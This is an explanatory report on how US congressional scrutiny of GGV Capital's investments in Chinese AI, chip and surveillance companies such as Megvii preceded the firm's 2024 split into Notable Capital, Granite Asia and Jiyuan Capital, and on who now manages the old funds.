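# GGV Capital's split into Notable Capital and Granite Asia, and the US scrutiny of its Chinese investments

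## How GGV Capital invested in both the United States and China

GGV Capital was a venture capital firm based in Menlo Park, California, that invested in young technology companies in the United States and China. In July 2023, a US House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) asked the firm about its holdings in Chinese artificial intelligence and chip companies. That September, the firm said it would split. According to a notice from GGV Capital, it became two firms on 29 March 2024. Notable Capital, based in Silicon Valley, invests in the United States, Israel, Europe and Latin America, and Granite Asia, based in Singapore, invests across Asia and the Pacific, including China.

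### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises money in separate funds, each of which usually runs for about ten years. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families. They promise a sum at the start and pay it in as the firm asks for it, but the firm, acting as the general partner, chooses which companies to invest in.

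The general partner charges a yearly management fee, usually about 2 per cent of the money investors have promised, which pays for salaries and offices. It also keeps a share of the profit, usually about 20 per cent. On a $1 billion fund that eventually returned $3 billion, the fee would start at about $20 million a year and the profit share would be about $400 million. Most start-ups return little or nothing, so the profit tends to come from a handful of companies that go public or are sold to a larger business.

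Good start-ups can often choose their investors, so venture firms compete on what they offer besides cash. *The CCP's Investors*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on its inquiry into GGV and four other firms, lists the help that American investors gave Chinese companies: expansion abroad, mentoring and management advice, recruitment, and introductions to other investors and industrial partners, who take a well-known backer as a sign of quality. That reputation can bring in more money than the original investment. Luong, an analyst of Chinese technology finance, gave an example in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024). Intel Capital, the investment arm of the American chip company, bought a stake in Easy Tech, a Chinese maker of AI chips. This raised Easy Tech's profile, and a state-backed venture firm in the city of Zhuhai then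 put in more. The amount an American investor put in can therefore understate its contribution, and nobody has a good way of measuring the non-financial help.

### Dollar funds and yuan funds

Foreign firms did much to build venture capital in China. From the late 1990s they backed Chinese internet companies and listed them on overseas stock exchanges, a way of cashing out that their Chinese rivals could not easily use, as Navas and Gao (2023) explain in *Examining US Investments in China*, a note for the data company PitchBook. These firms invested dollars, while funds raised in yuan developed alongside them and differed in character. People in the Chinese market still specify the currency when they talk about an investor.

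Dollar funds relied heavily on money from American institutions. They were larger than yuan funds and invested in internet software and later AI, where a company may need a lot of cash before it is clear whether it will make money. Yuan funds have tended to invest in slower, steadier businesses. Their limited partners include Chinese state and regional government bodies, which often have goals other than profit. These bodies commonly pursue such goals through government guidance funds, in which the state puts up 20 to 30 per cent of the target to attract other investors, though according to Luong these are often state-owned companies and state-run banks.

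A fund's currency is only a rough guide to whose money is in it. Navas and Gao note that some managers in China raise dollar funds with hardly any American limited partners because dollars make it easier to bring in foreign investors later and to list abroad. Conversely, the Select Committee found that some yuan funds tied to American firms had raised money from American limited partners.

A firm with only dollar funds cannot invest in every Chinese industry, because China restricts foreign investment in some of them. The Select Committee reported that some American firms set up yuan funds to get into those industries. A firm with both kinds of fund can choose the currency that suits a company's industry and likely listing exchange. But the limited partners in the dollar funds may want different things from the firm than those in the yuan funds.

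### One firm in two countries

GGV began in 2000 as Granite Global Ventures, which gave the firm its initials and later gave Granite Asia its name, according to The Star's *GGV Asia eyes expansion into private credit after split with US*. Jenny Lee opened its first Chinese office in Shanghai in 2005. In 2014, a managing partner said that people in China "considered" GGV a local firm, and roughly half of its partners reportedly worked there. Its early investments included Alibaba and Xiaomi in China and Airbnb and Slack in the United States.

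Sequoia Capital, a larger Californian firm, entered China in the same year by joining with local leaders to create Sequoia Capital China, which invested through its own funds. GGV instead invested in companies in both countries from the same dollar funds. When it raised money in 2016, GGV advertised a single global team investing across the two countries, and an investment officer at the Oregon State Treasury, one of its limited partners, praised its ability to invest "beyond local economic cycles". GGV argued that a partner who had seen a business model succeed in one country would recognise it sooner in the other. For example, managing partner Hans Tung said in *GGV raises a record $2.5 billion across its newest funds* (Shen, 2021) that the firm was looking for the next big consumer brand to come out of short-video apps such as TikTok.

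GGV's plans for its eighth main fund show how far the mixing went. AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported that the firm meant to put 45 per cent of that fund and its companion "top-up" fund into China and 45 per cent into the United States, with the remainder going to South-East Asia and elsewhere. The early-stage fund was to be half Chinese and 40 per cent American. When the fundraising closed in January 2021, GGV Capital (2021) announced $2.52 billion, the most in its history:

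- $1.464 billion for the main fund
- $366 million for the top-up fund, which puts more money into the main fund's best performers
- $610 million for the early-stage fund
- $80 million for a fund that invests alongside the others

At the planned proportions, the first three would have sent about $1.1 billion to China. This estimate applies a target to a later total, so the amount GGV actually invested may have been quite different. Whatever the exact figure, an American pension fund that joined the main fund was backing both Chinese and American companies and, as is usual with such funds, could not choose to invest in only one group.

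American institutions supplied much of this money. When GGV raised $1.88 billion in 2018, a company record, its backers were mainly dollar-based pension funds, family asset managers and universities, according to Yang's *GGV Capital raises US$1.88 billion*. DealStreetAsia quoted Lee thanking the California teachers' pension fund, Oregon's public employees' fund, the Rockefeller Foundation and the University of Texas's investment company. Commitments by American limited partners to Chinese venture capital peaked that year at 107 and fell to 31 in 2022, according to Navas and Gao. Half of GGV's money was bound for countries other than China, which may have made it easier to raise.

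GGV's associates set up the yuan funds in 2017 under a legally separate entity, now called Jiyuan Capital. The first fund closed in May 2018 with 1.5 billion yuan ($236 million), as Burroughs reported in *GGV closes debut renminbi VC fund at $236m* (2018). But the Select Committee found that a then-managing partner of GGV oversaw the yuan funds, and that at least two more partners worked for both the yuan and the dollar funds. GGV also included a second yuan fund, of about 3.4 billion yuan ($525 million), when it announced in January 2021 that it had $9.2 billion under management across 17 funds.

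Six managing partners ran the firm in its last years: Lee, Tung, Jixun Foo, Glenn Solomon, Jeff Richards and Eric Xu. Solomon, Richards and Tung worked from the United States. Tung had spent 2005 to 2013 in China, where he was an early investor in Xiaomi, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hans Tung*. Xu worked from China, and Lee and Foo were leading the Asian business from Singapore by the time of the split. All six were managing partners of the 2021 funds.

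In 2018 one of GGV's managing partners said that, unlike other American venture firms, GGV was "one fund" across the two countries. The firm later told the Select Committee that it had begun to change its approach to China that same year. Both statements may be true, but GGV kept the common structure. Its 2021 funds had the same six managing partners as its 2018 funds, whom it still described as a "single global investment team".

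### What CSET counted

GGV's place among American investors in Chinese AI became widely known in February 2023, when Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of American investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. They found 2,299 transactions in Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, and 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 per cent. Of the transactions involving Americans, 91 per cent were at the venture stages, when a young company has the most to gain from an investor's advice and well-known name.

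GGV took part in 43 Chinese AI deals, more than any other American investor, the South China Morning Post reported. That was about one in nine of the deals that included an American investor. *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023), a summary of the study by the law firm Winston & Strawn, lists the accelerator SOSV second with 38 and GSR Ventures third with 33. GGV's Chinese deals made up 38 per cent of its 112 AI deals worldwide. By that measure it was much less committed to China than GSR, at 53 per cent, or BlueRun Ventures, at 83 per cent. GGV ranked first partly because it did many AI deals worldwide.

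The study could not determine how much money GGV had invested, because Crunchbase lists the total raised in each round and the investors who took part, but not each investor's share. Rounds with at least one American investor raised $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in those years. An unknown part of that $40.2 billion came from Chinese and other investors, so the American contribution was probably well below it.

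CSET concluded that Chinese investors were the dominant source of money. Of the rounds with no American participant, investors from China alone accounted for 92 per cent by number and at least 71 per cent by value. That is about $50 billion, a little under half of everything Chinese AI companies raised, not counting what Chinese investors put into mixed rounds. The conclusion is very likely right, although the data do not quite prove it by value, as they do by number of deals.

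Cutting off American investment might not matter much if most of the money was Chinese. The study, as quoted by Winston & Strawn, doubted that screening American investment would have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI. A year later Luong told the commission that losing American expertise and contacts could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to find backers for their prototypes, and could also push Beijing further towards self-sufficiency.

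The Chinese state has since become a much larger investor. In the year when private venture funding was at its lowest, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new limited-partner money, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Beijing has also begun to restrict American investment. In late April 2026, its economic planning body told the AI companies Moonshot AI and StepFun, and TikTok's owner ByteDance, not to accept American capital without explicit clearance, Fortune (2026) reported. Both developments strengthen CSET's doubt about how much damage cutting off American money could do.

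### What the US lists of companies forbid

Some Chinese companies backed by American funds have ended up on US government lists, which differ a good deal in what they prohibit. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules, but listing does not by itself stop anyone from buying the organisation's shares. The Defense Department's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, covers companies that the department considers Chinese military companies. Listing harms a company's reputation and its chances of Pentagon business, but does not by itself ban investment.

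The Treasury keeps a third list, of companies in what it calls China's military-industrial complex. Unlike the other two, this list restricts investors, barring Americans from trading the companies' publicly traded securities. Venture funds mostly buy shares in private companies, so the ban doesn't cover their usual purchases. The Select Committee calls companies on any of the three lists "blacklisted", so readers can easily mistake an export restriction for a ban on investment.

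In 2023, CSET recommended a way to stop American investment in companies on the Entity List, possibly by making investors sell their existing holdings. No such mechanism existed when GGV was building its Chinese portfolio. The Select Committee found that the five venture firms it examined had put more than $35 million into one Chinese semiconductor company after the US government blacklisted the company for supporting the Chinese military.

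## The House investigation and what it found in GGV's portfolio

On 18 July 2023, five months after CSET published its count of 43 Chinese AI deals, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to two of GGV's managing partners, Jixun Foo and Jeff Richards. It cited that count and named four Chinese companies in which GGV had invested. One was Megvii, a facial-recognition company that the committee alleged "actively supports the surveillance of Uyghurs", a mostly Muslim minority in the western region of Xinjiang. The other three designed chips: Cygnus Semi for connected devices on 5G networks, Moore Threads for graphics processing, and Axera for AI. The committee had found those three in a trade website's round-ups of start-up funding, and it accused them only of working in a sensitive field.

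The committee's leaders, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, argued that no technology company in China is truly private. They based this on military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of removing the barriers separating civilian research and business from the defence industry.

They gave GGV two weeks, until 1 August, to list every company working on AI, chips or quantum computing in China that it or its affiliates had backed. For each one, they wanted to know how much GGV had invested and when, what advice and influence came with the investment, why GGV had made it, and whether anyone had raised concerns about human rights or national security. They also asked for the names of any limited partners based in China or managing Chinese state money, and for GGV's plans in case the US government put a company GGV had backed on a sanctions or trade list.

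A House resolution authorizes the committee to investigate the Chinese Communist Party's economic, technological and security progress and to recommend policy. The committee also has subpoena power, according to the South China Morning Post's *US House panel scrutinises four venture capital firms investing in Chinese AI*, and it told GGV to preserve all its documents on the subject, including emails. The law firm Winston & Strawn warned venture firms that the committee might pass what it learned to the officials who run sanctions and export controls. GGV declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *US House Committee Probes VC Firms' China Tech Investments* (2023).

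Three other firms received letters that day. Reuters' *Congressional panel probes US firms' investments in China* (2023) gives the main complaint against each. Walden International had backed Intellifusion and Qualcomm Ventures had backed SenseTime, both blacklisted over the treatment of Uyghurs. GSR Ventures had backed Horizon Robotics, an AI chip company that the committee linked to the Chinese military. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) later explained that it picked the four firms because public data showed they were among the leading American venture investors in Chinese AI. It added Sequoia Capital to the investigation in October 2023.

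### How the committee gathered its evidence

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report, *The CCP's Investors*, on 8 February 2024. Each of the five firms had identified its investments in the two sectors and supplied details about a smaller set, and senior executives at several firms had given interviews. Committee staff then searched Chinese news stories, company websites and government procurement records to find out what the companies did and who their customers were. The report therefore relies on GGV's own documents for what the firm paid and thought, and mostly on public material for the companies' links to the military and police.

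The committee counted yuan funds alongside dollar funds because the two often shared partners, contacts and a name. It reported many of the amounts as ranges and put the midpoints in its tables, so its figure of about $18 million for Megvii represents a range of $15 million to $20 million.

The firms did not disclose everything. One of the smaller firms had invested more than $700 million in Chinese chip and AI companies since 2010, but the report lists only a fraction of that. GSR at first refused to say anything about its yuan investments. After long negotiations, it gave a combined figure of $15 million for five companies but withheld the exact amounts, citing Chinese data-privacy rules.

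Several firms said they were afraid of the Chinese authorities. At one, staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information about the funds, and a representative recalled that a client, a general partner, had disappeared and later turned up in a Chinese prison. Another firm told the committee that the Chinese government was "actively pressuring" venture firms not to cooperate. Its portfolio companies and limited partners also urged it to stay silent, and shortly before the inquiry opened, the authorities had, without explanation, barred one of its senior employees from leaving the country.

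The committee did not name these firms, so none of this can be attributed to GGV. The firms also had a motive to explain why they had disclosed so little. Still, their fear is plausible because China's revised counter-espionage law treats any document related to "national security and interests" much like a state secret.

The committee counted at least $3 billion in investments. About $1.9 billion went to AI companies that the committee tied to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses. The rest, more than $1 billion according to the report and $1.2 billion according to the press release, went to more than 150 chip companies. The committee tied only about $180 million of that to the military, and it counted the remainder because it believed that investment in any Chinese chip company helps China compete with the United States. Reuters' *US lawmakers accuse VC firms of funding Chinese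 military-linked firms* (2024) described the whole $3 billion as going to companies that support the military and repression in Xinjiang, which is more than the committee showed.

### Megvii

GGV began investing in Megvii in February 2019. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained an internal memo on the deal that GGV staff had written three months before the investment. The staff repeatedly and favourably noted that Chinese government bodies used Megvii's technology, among them the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. They wrote of "explosion growth" in public-security uses of AI as the government paid for projects such as Safe City and Smart City Brain, but did not mention abuse of the technology as a risk.

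According to the committee, roughly two-thirds of Megvii's revenue came from Chinese surveillance projects in the year GGV invested. The committee took this figure from IPVM, a trade publication on the surveillance industry. IPVM published its analysis in August 2019, so the figure can't cover that whole year.

Some of Megvii's links to Xinjiang were already public. In 2017, Chinese media called it an "official technical support unit" of a police video laboratory there, and a September 2018 article described the launch of its City Sky Eye 2.0 system at a Xinjiang police-equipment fair. The American reporting that the committee relied on came later. The July letter cited an April 2019 New York Times article on the use of facial recognition to track Uyghurs, and IPVM reported in December 2020 that Megvii and Huawei had tested a "Uyghur alarm" to pick out members of the minority in a crowd.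 By late 2018, GGV had been working in China for 13 years, and anyone checking on Megvii in Chinese could have found the connection to Xinjiang.

The US listings of Megvii all came after GGV first invested. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in October 2019, eight months after that investment. The Treasury put it on its list of military-industrial companies in December 2021, and the Defense Department added it to the 1260H list on 31 January 2024, a week before the committee's report came out. The South China Morning Post's *China tech* noted in its story on the findings that Beijing denies any human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

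GGV made four points in reply:

- American investment banks were working on Megvii's stock-market listing at around the time GGV invested.
- Megvii's public prospectus stated that its technology was for "civil purposes".
- GGV was not aware at the time of any abuse of the technology as an investment risk.
- GGV had since tried to sell its stake but had struggled, partly because few buyers wanted the shares.

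The point about the banks has some merit, since it shows that other American institutions saw nothing disqualifying in Megvii. The prospectus is weaker evidence, because a company writes one to sell its shares, and this one seems to date from the summer of 2019, after GGV first invested. The third reply is hard to assess because its wording could mean that GGV knew of no abuse or that it had not thought of abuse as a financial risk. Either is compatible with the memo, which shows that GGV knew the police were a major customer and saw this as a reason to invest. The memo does not show that GGV knew how the police in Xinjiang were using the software. As for the difficulty in selling, few investors would want a private stake in a company on three US government lists.

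The committee found similar reasoning in another GGV memo, about a company that the committee linked to the military but did not name in that passage. GGV cited possible state support under Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan to lead in advanced industries, as a reason to invest. Venture investors commonly favour companies with government backing, so the memo is little evidence of what GGV thought of the plan's aims. But it suggests that GGV treated Chinese industrial policy as a commercial advantage at a time when US policymakers were coming to see it as a threat.

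### The other holdings

Cygnus Semi and Axera, two of the four companies in the July letter, do not appear in the report, but the committee described nine other GGV investments. The table gives their status as of February 2024. The committee said it had recorded any sales, and "none noted" means it mentioned none for that investment.

| Company | GGV's investment | Date | What the committee alleged | Exit |
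|---|---|---|---|---|
| NJTF, industrial software | $10–15 million, in yuan | Not given | Works with "domestic military units"; bid on at least one military project | None noted |
| AirLook, drones | $5–10 million, in yuan | Not given | Calls itself a "military-civilian integration enterprise"; has an agreement with part of a missile maker | None noted |
| Black Lake, factory software | Not disclosed | Led a round in 2017 | Sells to Norinco, a state-owned arms maker | None noted |
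| RT-Thread, software for chips | $5–10 million | Not given | Has partners on the Entity List | GGV trying to sell |
| Moore Threads, AI chips | Not disclosed; probably in yuan | Not given | On the Entity List since October 2023 | None noted |
| Daqo New Energy, polysilicon | Over $20 million | 2009 | Subsidiary on the Entity List since 2021 over forced labour | Sold 2014 |
| Alibaba, e-commerce and cloud computing | $5–10 million | From 2003 | Cloud arm made agreements with Norinco and a military university in 2017 | Sold 2012 |
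| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | $600,000 | 2020 | Works with police; spreads state propaganda | Sold 2023 |
| Musical.ly, video app | Not disclosed | Co-led two rounds | Became part of TikTok | ByteDance bought it in 2017 |

NJTF comes closest to dealing directly with the military. The phrase "domestic military units" comes from a 2022 recruitment notice, and the company's website lists partners in aerospace and shipbuilding. The committee called these partners military entities, but those it named are mainly universities with strong defence ties and state-owned defence companies. The committee also reported that NJTF had bid for a military project, but did not say whether the bid succeeded.

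AirLook's chief executive talked openly about putting military technology to civilian use and said the company had benefited from policies that encourage this. One of its two core team members came from a military drone team. AirLook's agreement with a data centre belonging to China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a major military contractor, covered collecting and analysing data for government departments and research institutes. The agreement is a direct tie to a defence company, but not evidence of a sale to the armed forces. GGV made both investments in yuan, so they probably date from 2017, when its associates set up the yuan funds, or later.

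Black Lake and RT-Thread are linked indirectly, through their customers and partners. Black Lake makes software for running factories, and Norinco is one of its customers. RT-Thread promotes the chip designer Phytium as a partner. Phytium's technology has been used in military research on hypersonic weapons, but the committee did not show that RT-Thread had any part in that research. The committee also named Hikvision and iFlytek, both blacklisted over the treatment of Uyghurs, as RT-Thread customers. Large state-owned and blacklisted companies buy from many suppliers in China, so counting such indirect links would implicate much of the country's business software industry.

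The committee objected to GGV's investment in Moore Threads because the company makes AI chips, which US export controls are meant to keep China from developing. The Commerce Department put Moore Threads on the Entity List three months after the July letter. The committee attributed the investment to GGV's yuan business, now Jiyuan Capital.

GGV sold its Alibaba shares five years before the cloud agreements the committee complained about, and it exited Daqo seven years before the Commerce Department listed Daqo's subsidiary. Even so, the committee included about $8 million for Alibaba in its total for AI companies that support the military or its contractors. It argued that a company still benefits from early money after the investor leaves, and that a start-up may become a military supplier without having planned to. That is a good reason to think about which industries Americans should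 fund in future, but it doesn't justify blaming GGV for what Alibaba did in 2017.

GGV's role in TikTok came more from its investment in Musical.ly than from its small stake in ByteDance. The firm had a seat on Musical.ly's board, and its lead partner on the investment supported the sale to ByteDance, which merged the app into TikTok.

### How much money was involved

The committee published no total for GGV. The amounts it disclosed, including Megvii's, add up to roughly $60 million to $86 million, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the $3 billion. This is a minimum, because the committee gave no figures for Black Lake, Moore Threads, Musical.ly or Xiaomi, which it listed as a GGV-backed member of China's "national team" for AI. But the sum also includes over $20 million for Daqo, which the committee mentioned only in passing and so may not have counted in the $3 billion.

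Sequoia and its Chinese arm put $1.4 billion into ByteDance alone, about 20 times the total disclosed for GGV. That investment makes up nearly half of the committee's overall total and almost three-quarters of its AI total.

GGV had the most Chinese AI deals of any American investor but only a small share of the money, because a count of deals gives a small stake in a young company the same weight as a huge one in ByteDance. The committee also described only a fraction of GGV's deals in any detail. GGV had planned to put about $1.1 billion from its 2021 funds into China, so the holdings the committee criticised were probably a small part of its Chinese business.

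### Advice and introductions

The committee thought the help American firms gave Chinese companies mattered as much as the money. A GGV team helped its portfolio companies with recruitment, marketing and business development, and the firm ran a finance course with Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of its portfolio companies said GGV's American partners brought Chinese start-ups to Silicon Valley and introduced them to useful people there. A GGV partner told the committee he acted as "a part time therapist" to founders, counselling them through decisions such as lay-offs.

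Most of this is ordinary venture capital work, and the committee's only example of GGV advising a company in the table was the Musical.ly board seat. The committee had much stronger evidence against Walden. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from 2001 to 2018, and for part of that time he also ran an American company that makes chip-design software.

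### The firms' defence

The committee did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, according to ABS News Service's *American Firms Invested $1 Billion in Chinese Chips, Lawmakers Find* (2024). GGV responded with a list of corrections and clarifications and said it had complied with all applicable laws. It was trying to sell its stakes in three of the companies. Qualcomm said its own investments came to less than 2 per cent of the total. A Chinese embassy spokesman said some Americans were using national security and human rights as a pretext to limit ordinary trade and technology cooperation, the South China Morning Post reported.

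Some of the firms also argued that they had invested when relations were better and the US government encouraged it, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Backed 'Problematic' Chinese Companies, House Panel Says* (2024) noted. In its papers, GGV described "an era of optimism lasting about 15 years". The committee agreed that Washington had encouraged investment in the belief that closer economic ties would make China more liberal. ABS News Service reported that Gallagher called this a "logical" bet that "just happened to have failed", but said there was no longer any excuse.

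This defence works well for Alibaba in 2003 and Daqo in 2009 but is much less convincing for Megvii. GGV told the committee that it had begun to change its approach to China in 2018, and it wrote the memo praising Megvii's police business in November of that year.

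## How the firm was divided and what each half became

At the start of 2023, GGV was still presenting itself to American pension funds as a single firm that worked in both the United States and China. GGV Capital's *The Partner of Choice for Entrepreneurs Globally* (2023), a January presentation to Rhode Island's state pension system, described "one core team across U.S. and Asia". Of the firm's 118 staff, 57 worked in China. GGV wanted to raise $2 billion for a ninth main fund and its top-up fund, with 40 to 50 per cent going to the United States and Israel and 30 to 40 per cent to China. It had also begun to separate its early-stage investing by region, proposing one $350 million fund for the United States, Latin America and Europe and another of the same size for China and South and South-East Asia.

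Eight months later, on 21 September 2023, GGV announced that it would give up the common structure and become two "completely independent" partnerships with new names by the end of March 2024. It said the yuan funds would continue separately as Jiyuan Capital, and the news service Odaily reported that Eric Xu would keep running them. GGV's six managing partners therefore split among three firms, and Oren Yunger joined the leaders of the American one.

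| | Notable Capital | Granite Asia | Jiyuan Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders at the split | Glenn Solomon, Hans Tung, Jeff Richards, Oren Yunger | Jenny Lee, Jixun Foo | Eric Xu |
| Offices | Silicon Valley, San Francisco, New York | Singapore, Shanghai, Beijing | Shanghai |
| Main markets | United States, Israel, Europe, Latin America | South-East Asia, Japan, China, India, Australia | China |

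The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report in February 2024, after GGV had announced the split but before it took effect on 29 March 2024. The committee wrote in one passage that GGV had already spun off its China business in 2023, but in another that GGV had announced that year that it intended to split. Both successors dropped the GGV name, though the old funds still have it in their legal names.

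Jiyuan has said little in public since. The day after the announcement, its Shanghai team promised more local investment and quicker decisions, according to *US Venture Firm GGV Capital to Split Off China Business* (Dou, 2023). GGV said the yuan funds would "continue" to operate independently, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's finding that several partners had worked for both the yuan and dollar funds. If Xu now works only for Jiyuan, the split ended at least his part in that overlap. GGV did not say whether partners at the other two firms kept a financial interest in Jiyuan.

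### Why GGV split

GGV explained the split only vaguely, saying that the investment landscape had "shifted significantly" over the past decade and that the operating environment had become "highly complex". Toh, in *Another top Silicon Valley investor is splitting off its China business*, asked whether the new US restrictions or wider political tensions had contributed, and GGV declined to comment.

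GGV's January 2023 plan for separate early-stage funds gives some support to its claim that it had been changing its approach to China since 2018. But GGV was also seeking $2 billion for a fund covering both countries, so it had probably not yet decided to split. Whatever led to that decision most likely happened between January and September 2023.

Sequoia announced its own break-up in June, the committee wrote to GGV in July, and in August President Biden signed an executive order that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Investment firms focused on China were also raising less in dollars, with only $5.6 billion raised by that September compared with $20.6 billion in all of 2022, according to *US venture firm GGV Capital to separate China business* (Wu and Liu, 2023).

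The political pressure probably mattered so much because of GGV's fundraising. The firm had told US regulators in February that it wanted to raise $2.5 billion, so it may well have still been asking American institutions for money when the committee's letter and the executive order arrived. James Huang, founder of the China-focused venture firm Panacea Venture, told Wu and Liu that the split was "a correct decision" because investors who were cautious about China could now back only the American business.

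Poor results are a less convincing explanation. GGV reported an average net return of 17 per cent a year across all its funds up to June 2022, although part of that return was based on the estimated value of companies it had not yet sold.

The committee pointed out that GGV's decision came soon after the inquiry began, and Osawa and Clark also linked the two in *Another Major Venture Firm to Separate China Investment Partners Following U.S. Pressure*. The timing makes some influence likely. But Sequoia had announced its split without receiving a letter from the committee, and Sraders (2023) wrote at the time that venture firms were already growing wary of China. BlueRun Ventures, which the committee was not investigating, renamed its Chinese branch eight days before GGV's announcement. GGV might well have split anyway, in which case the inquiry mainly made it happen sooner.

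### How Sequoia's split differed

Sequoia's Chinese arm, now called HongShan, already had its own funds and chose its own investments, so it was easier to separate than GGV's businesses, whose dollar funds held companies in both the US and China. About 20 per cent of the profit share from each deal had gone to the top of the Sequoia group, which also checked every deal for compliance with US law. In a letter to Sequoia dated 18 October 2023, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote that both arrangements were to end by March 2024 and that HongShan would stop sharing profits even from existing funds. The committee opened an inquiry into Sequoia with this letter, even though the firm had announced its split four months earlier. GGV never published terms like Sequoia's for dividing the profits.

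### Who manages the old Chinese investments

When GGV announced the split, Wu and Liu noted that it was unclear who would manage the existing dollar funds. Neither successor has published a full answer, but company filings provide a partial one.

In its launch statement, Granite Asia (2024) said it would keep managing its existing portfolio in South-East Asia, China and India. It put Lee's and Foo's combined portfolio at $5 billion, more than half of the $9.2 billion GGV had under management, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

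Manycore, a Chinese company that makes software for designing interiors and training robots, listed in Hong Kong in April 2026. Two GGV funds from the firm's fifth generation, which dates from 2014, still owned 10.43 per cent of it at the listing, according to the allotment results from Manycore Tech (2026). That stake was worth about HK$1.35 billion (roughly $170 million) at the offer price. The larger fund had held 11.11 per cent before the listing, according to Taibo's *Qunhe Technology launches IPO*, and Manycore's issue of new shares explains the entire fall to 10.06 per cent. The GGV funds therefore seem to have sold nothing in the offering, and they had agreed not to sell until after 16 October 2026.

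Foo sits on Manycore's board, and Fortune (2026) interviewed him as an early backer of the company from Granite Asia. So a Granite Asia partner looks after an investment that an old GGV fund owns.

The American firm has not shed its Chinese holdings either. Large investment managers must report their US-listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. Notable's management company, which VCBeast identifies as the former GGV Management, reported seven holdings worth $78.4 million as of the end of September 2025, according to Blarkad's *Notable Capital Management, L.L.C. Q3 2025 13F-HR Holdings* (2025). The largest was Kanzhun, a Chinese recruitment company.

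In a later report, the total had fallen to $53.4 million. VCP Scanner's *Notable Capital Management, L.L.C. 13F Portfolio* shows Kanzhun making up 59 per cent of it and Full Truck Alliance, a Chinese freight company, another 13 per cent. These investments almost certainly predate the split, and the reports leave out private companies and those listed outside the US. But the reports show that Notable still had authority over shares in Chinese companies two years after becoming a separate American firm.

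It is not publicly known whether Notable's partners still profit from the old Chinese investments. Partners in a venture fund typically keep a share of the profit from investments made while they ran it, even if they later leave. Unless GGV's partners bought each other out or renegotiated, Solomon, Tung and Richards probably still stand to gain from Chinese investments such as Manycore, and Lee and Foo from the same funds' American investments.

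American limited partners very likely remain in the old funds too, since the firm's split would not normally have allowed them to withdraw their money. A 2023 analysis quoted in the encyclopedia article *GGV Capital* found that six American pension funds and endowments had committed around $2 billion to GGV in the previous decade. GGV never published which investors stayed in each fund or how much American money was still invested in China.

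There are also signs that Americans could invest in the newer Asian funds. AUM13F's *Notable Capital Management LLC*, a compilation of regulatory filings, links the general partner of the planned Asian early-stage fund to four of the notices that firms file in the US when they sell fund interests privately, so GGV was probably offering the fund to American investors. Granite Asia's management company has also been registered with the SEC as an investment adviser since 2024, according to Altss' *Granite Asia Capital*. A firm with American clients would be expected to register, but registration doesn't prove that Granite Asia has any.

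### What the committee thought of the splits

The House Select Committee on the CCP called the GGV and Sequoia splits "a step in the right direction" because Chinese companies would probably receive less American technical and management expertise. This seems right for GGV, whose American partners had introduced Chinese founders to people in Silicon Valley. But the effect is limited because Lee and Foo had spent nearly two decades at GGV and took that experience with them, along with offices in Shanghai and Beijing.

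The committee was much less hopeful about the flow of American money. American pension funds and endowments could go on investing in the Chinese businesses, which would no longer have an American parent responsible for their investments. In its letter to Sequoia, the committee argued that the split could therefore put some investments outside the rules that the executive order called for, because a firm linked to Sequoia would have had to follow them and an independent foreign firm might not. It concluded that the government would have to cover limited partners' investments in a fund as well as the fund's investments in companies.

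The evidence for this argument was stronger for HongShan than for GGV's Asian half. Americans had made up 60 to 70 per cent of the limited partners in Sequoia's Chinese arm for most of its existence, and were still about half in 2023. The committee gave no comparable figure for GGV, although American institutions had supplied much of the money for its dollar funds.

The committee also worried that, once independent, HongShan and GGV's Asian half might invest more in Silicon Valley start-ups and learn about new American technology. Granite Asia has since made at least one sizeable American investment, leading a $60 million round in June 2025 for Centific, a Washington State company that prepares data for AI, according to F4 Fund. This may be the kind of deal the committee feared, depending on how closely one identifies a Singaporean firm with China, but the investment alone is not evidence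 that technology reached China.

### Granite Asia since 2024

Granite Asia has become less of a pure venture firm. Days after the split, The Star reported that the firm planned to move into private credit (lending directly to companies instead of buying shares in them) and would probably wait at least one to two years before raising another venture fund. It now lends to profitable, growing companies across Asia, using deals that combine features of loans and shares.

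The money for this has come largely from Asian governments. In May 2025, Granite Asia had commitments of more than $250 million towards a $500 million credit fund from Asian sovereign wealth funds, its own partners and founders it knew, according to Bloomberg Law's *Granite Asia Gets $250 Million to Anchor Private Credit Fund* (2025). By December, the total had passed $350 million. The main backers it named were three state investors: Singapore's Temasek, Malaysia's Khazanah and the Indonesia Investment Authority. The Indonesian fund had already formed a $1.2 billion partnership with the firm in November 2024 to invest in the country's technology companies.

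Two smaller funds followed. In April 2025, Granite Asia and the Japanese private equity firm Integral launched a $100 million fund for companies with strong ties to Japan, according to TechNode Global's *Granite Asia*. In February 2026, Granite Asia and the Singaporean bank DBS closed a $110 million "AI IPO Fund", which Granite Asia's *News & Insights* presents as a way to speed the growth of young Asian companies.

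With these backers, Granite Asia's newer business appears less dependent on American money than GGV was. The firm's link to Singapore's government dates back to 2000, when Teo Ming Kian, now one of its advisers, helped set up GGV through a state programme to encourage technology start-ups. Another adviser, Teh Kok Peng, is a former executive of the sovereign wealth fund GIC.

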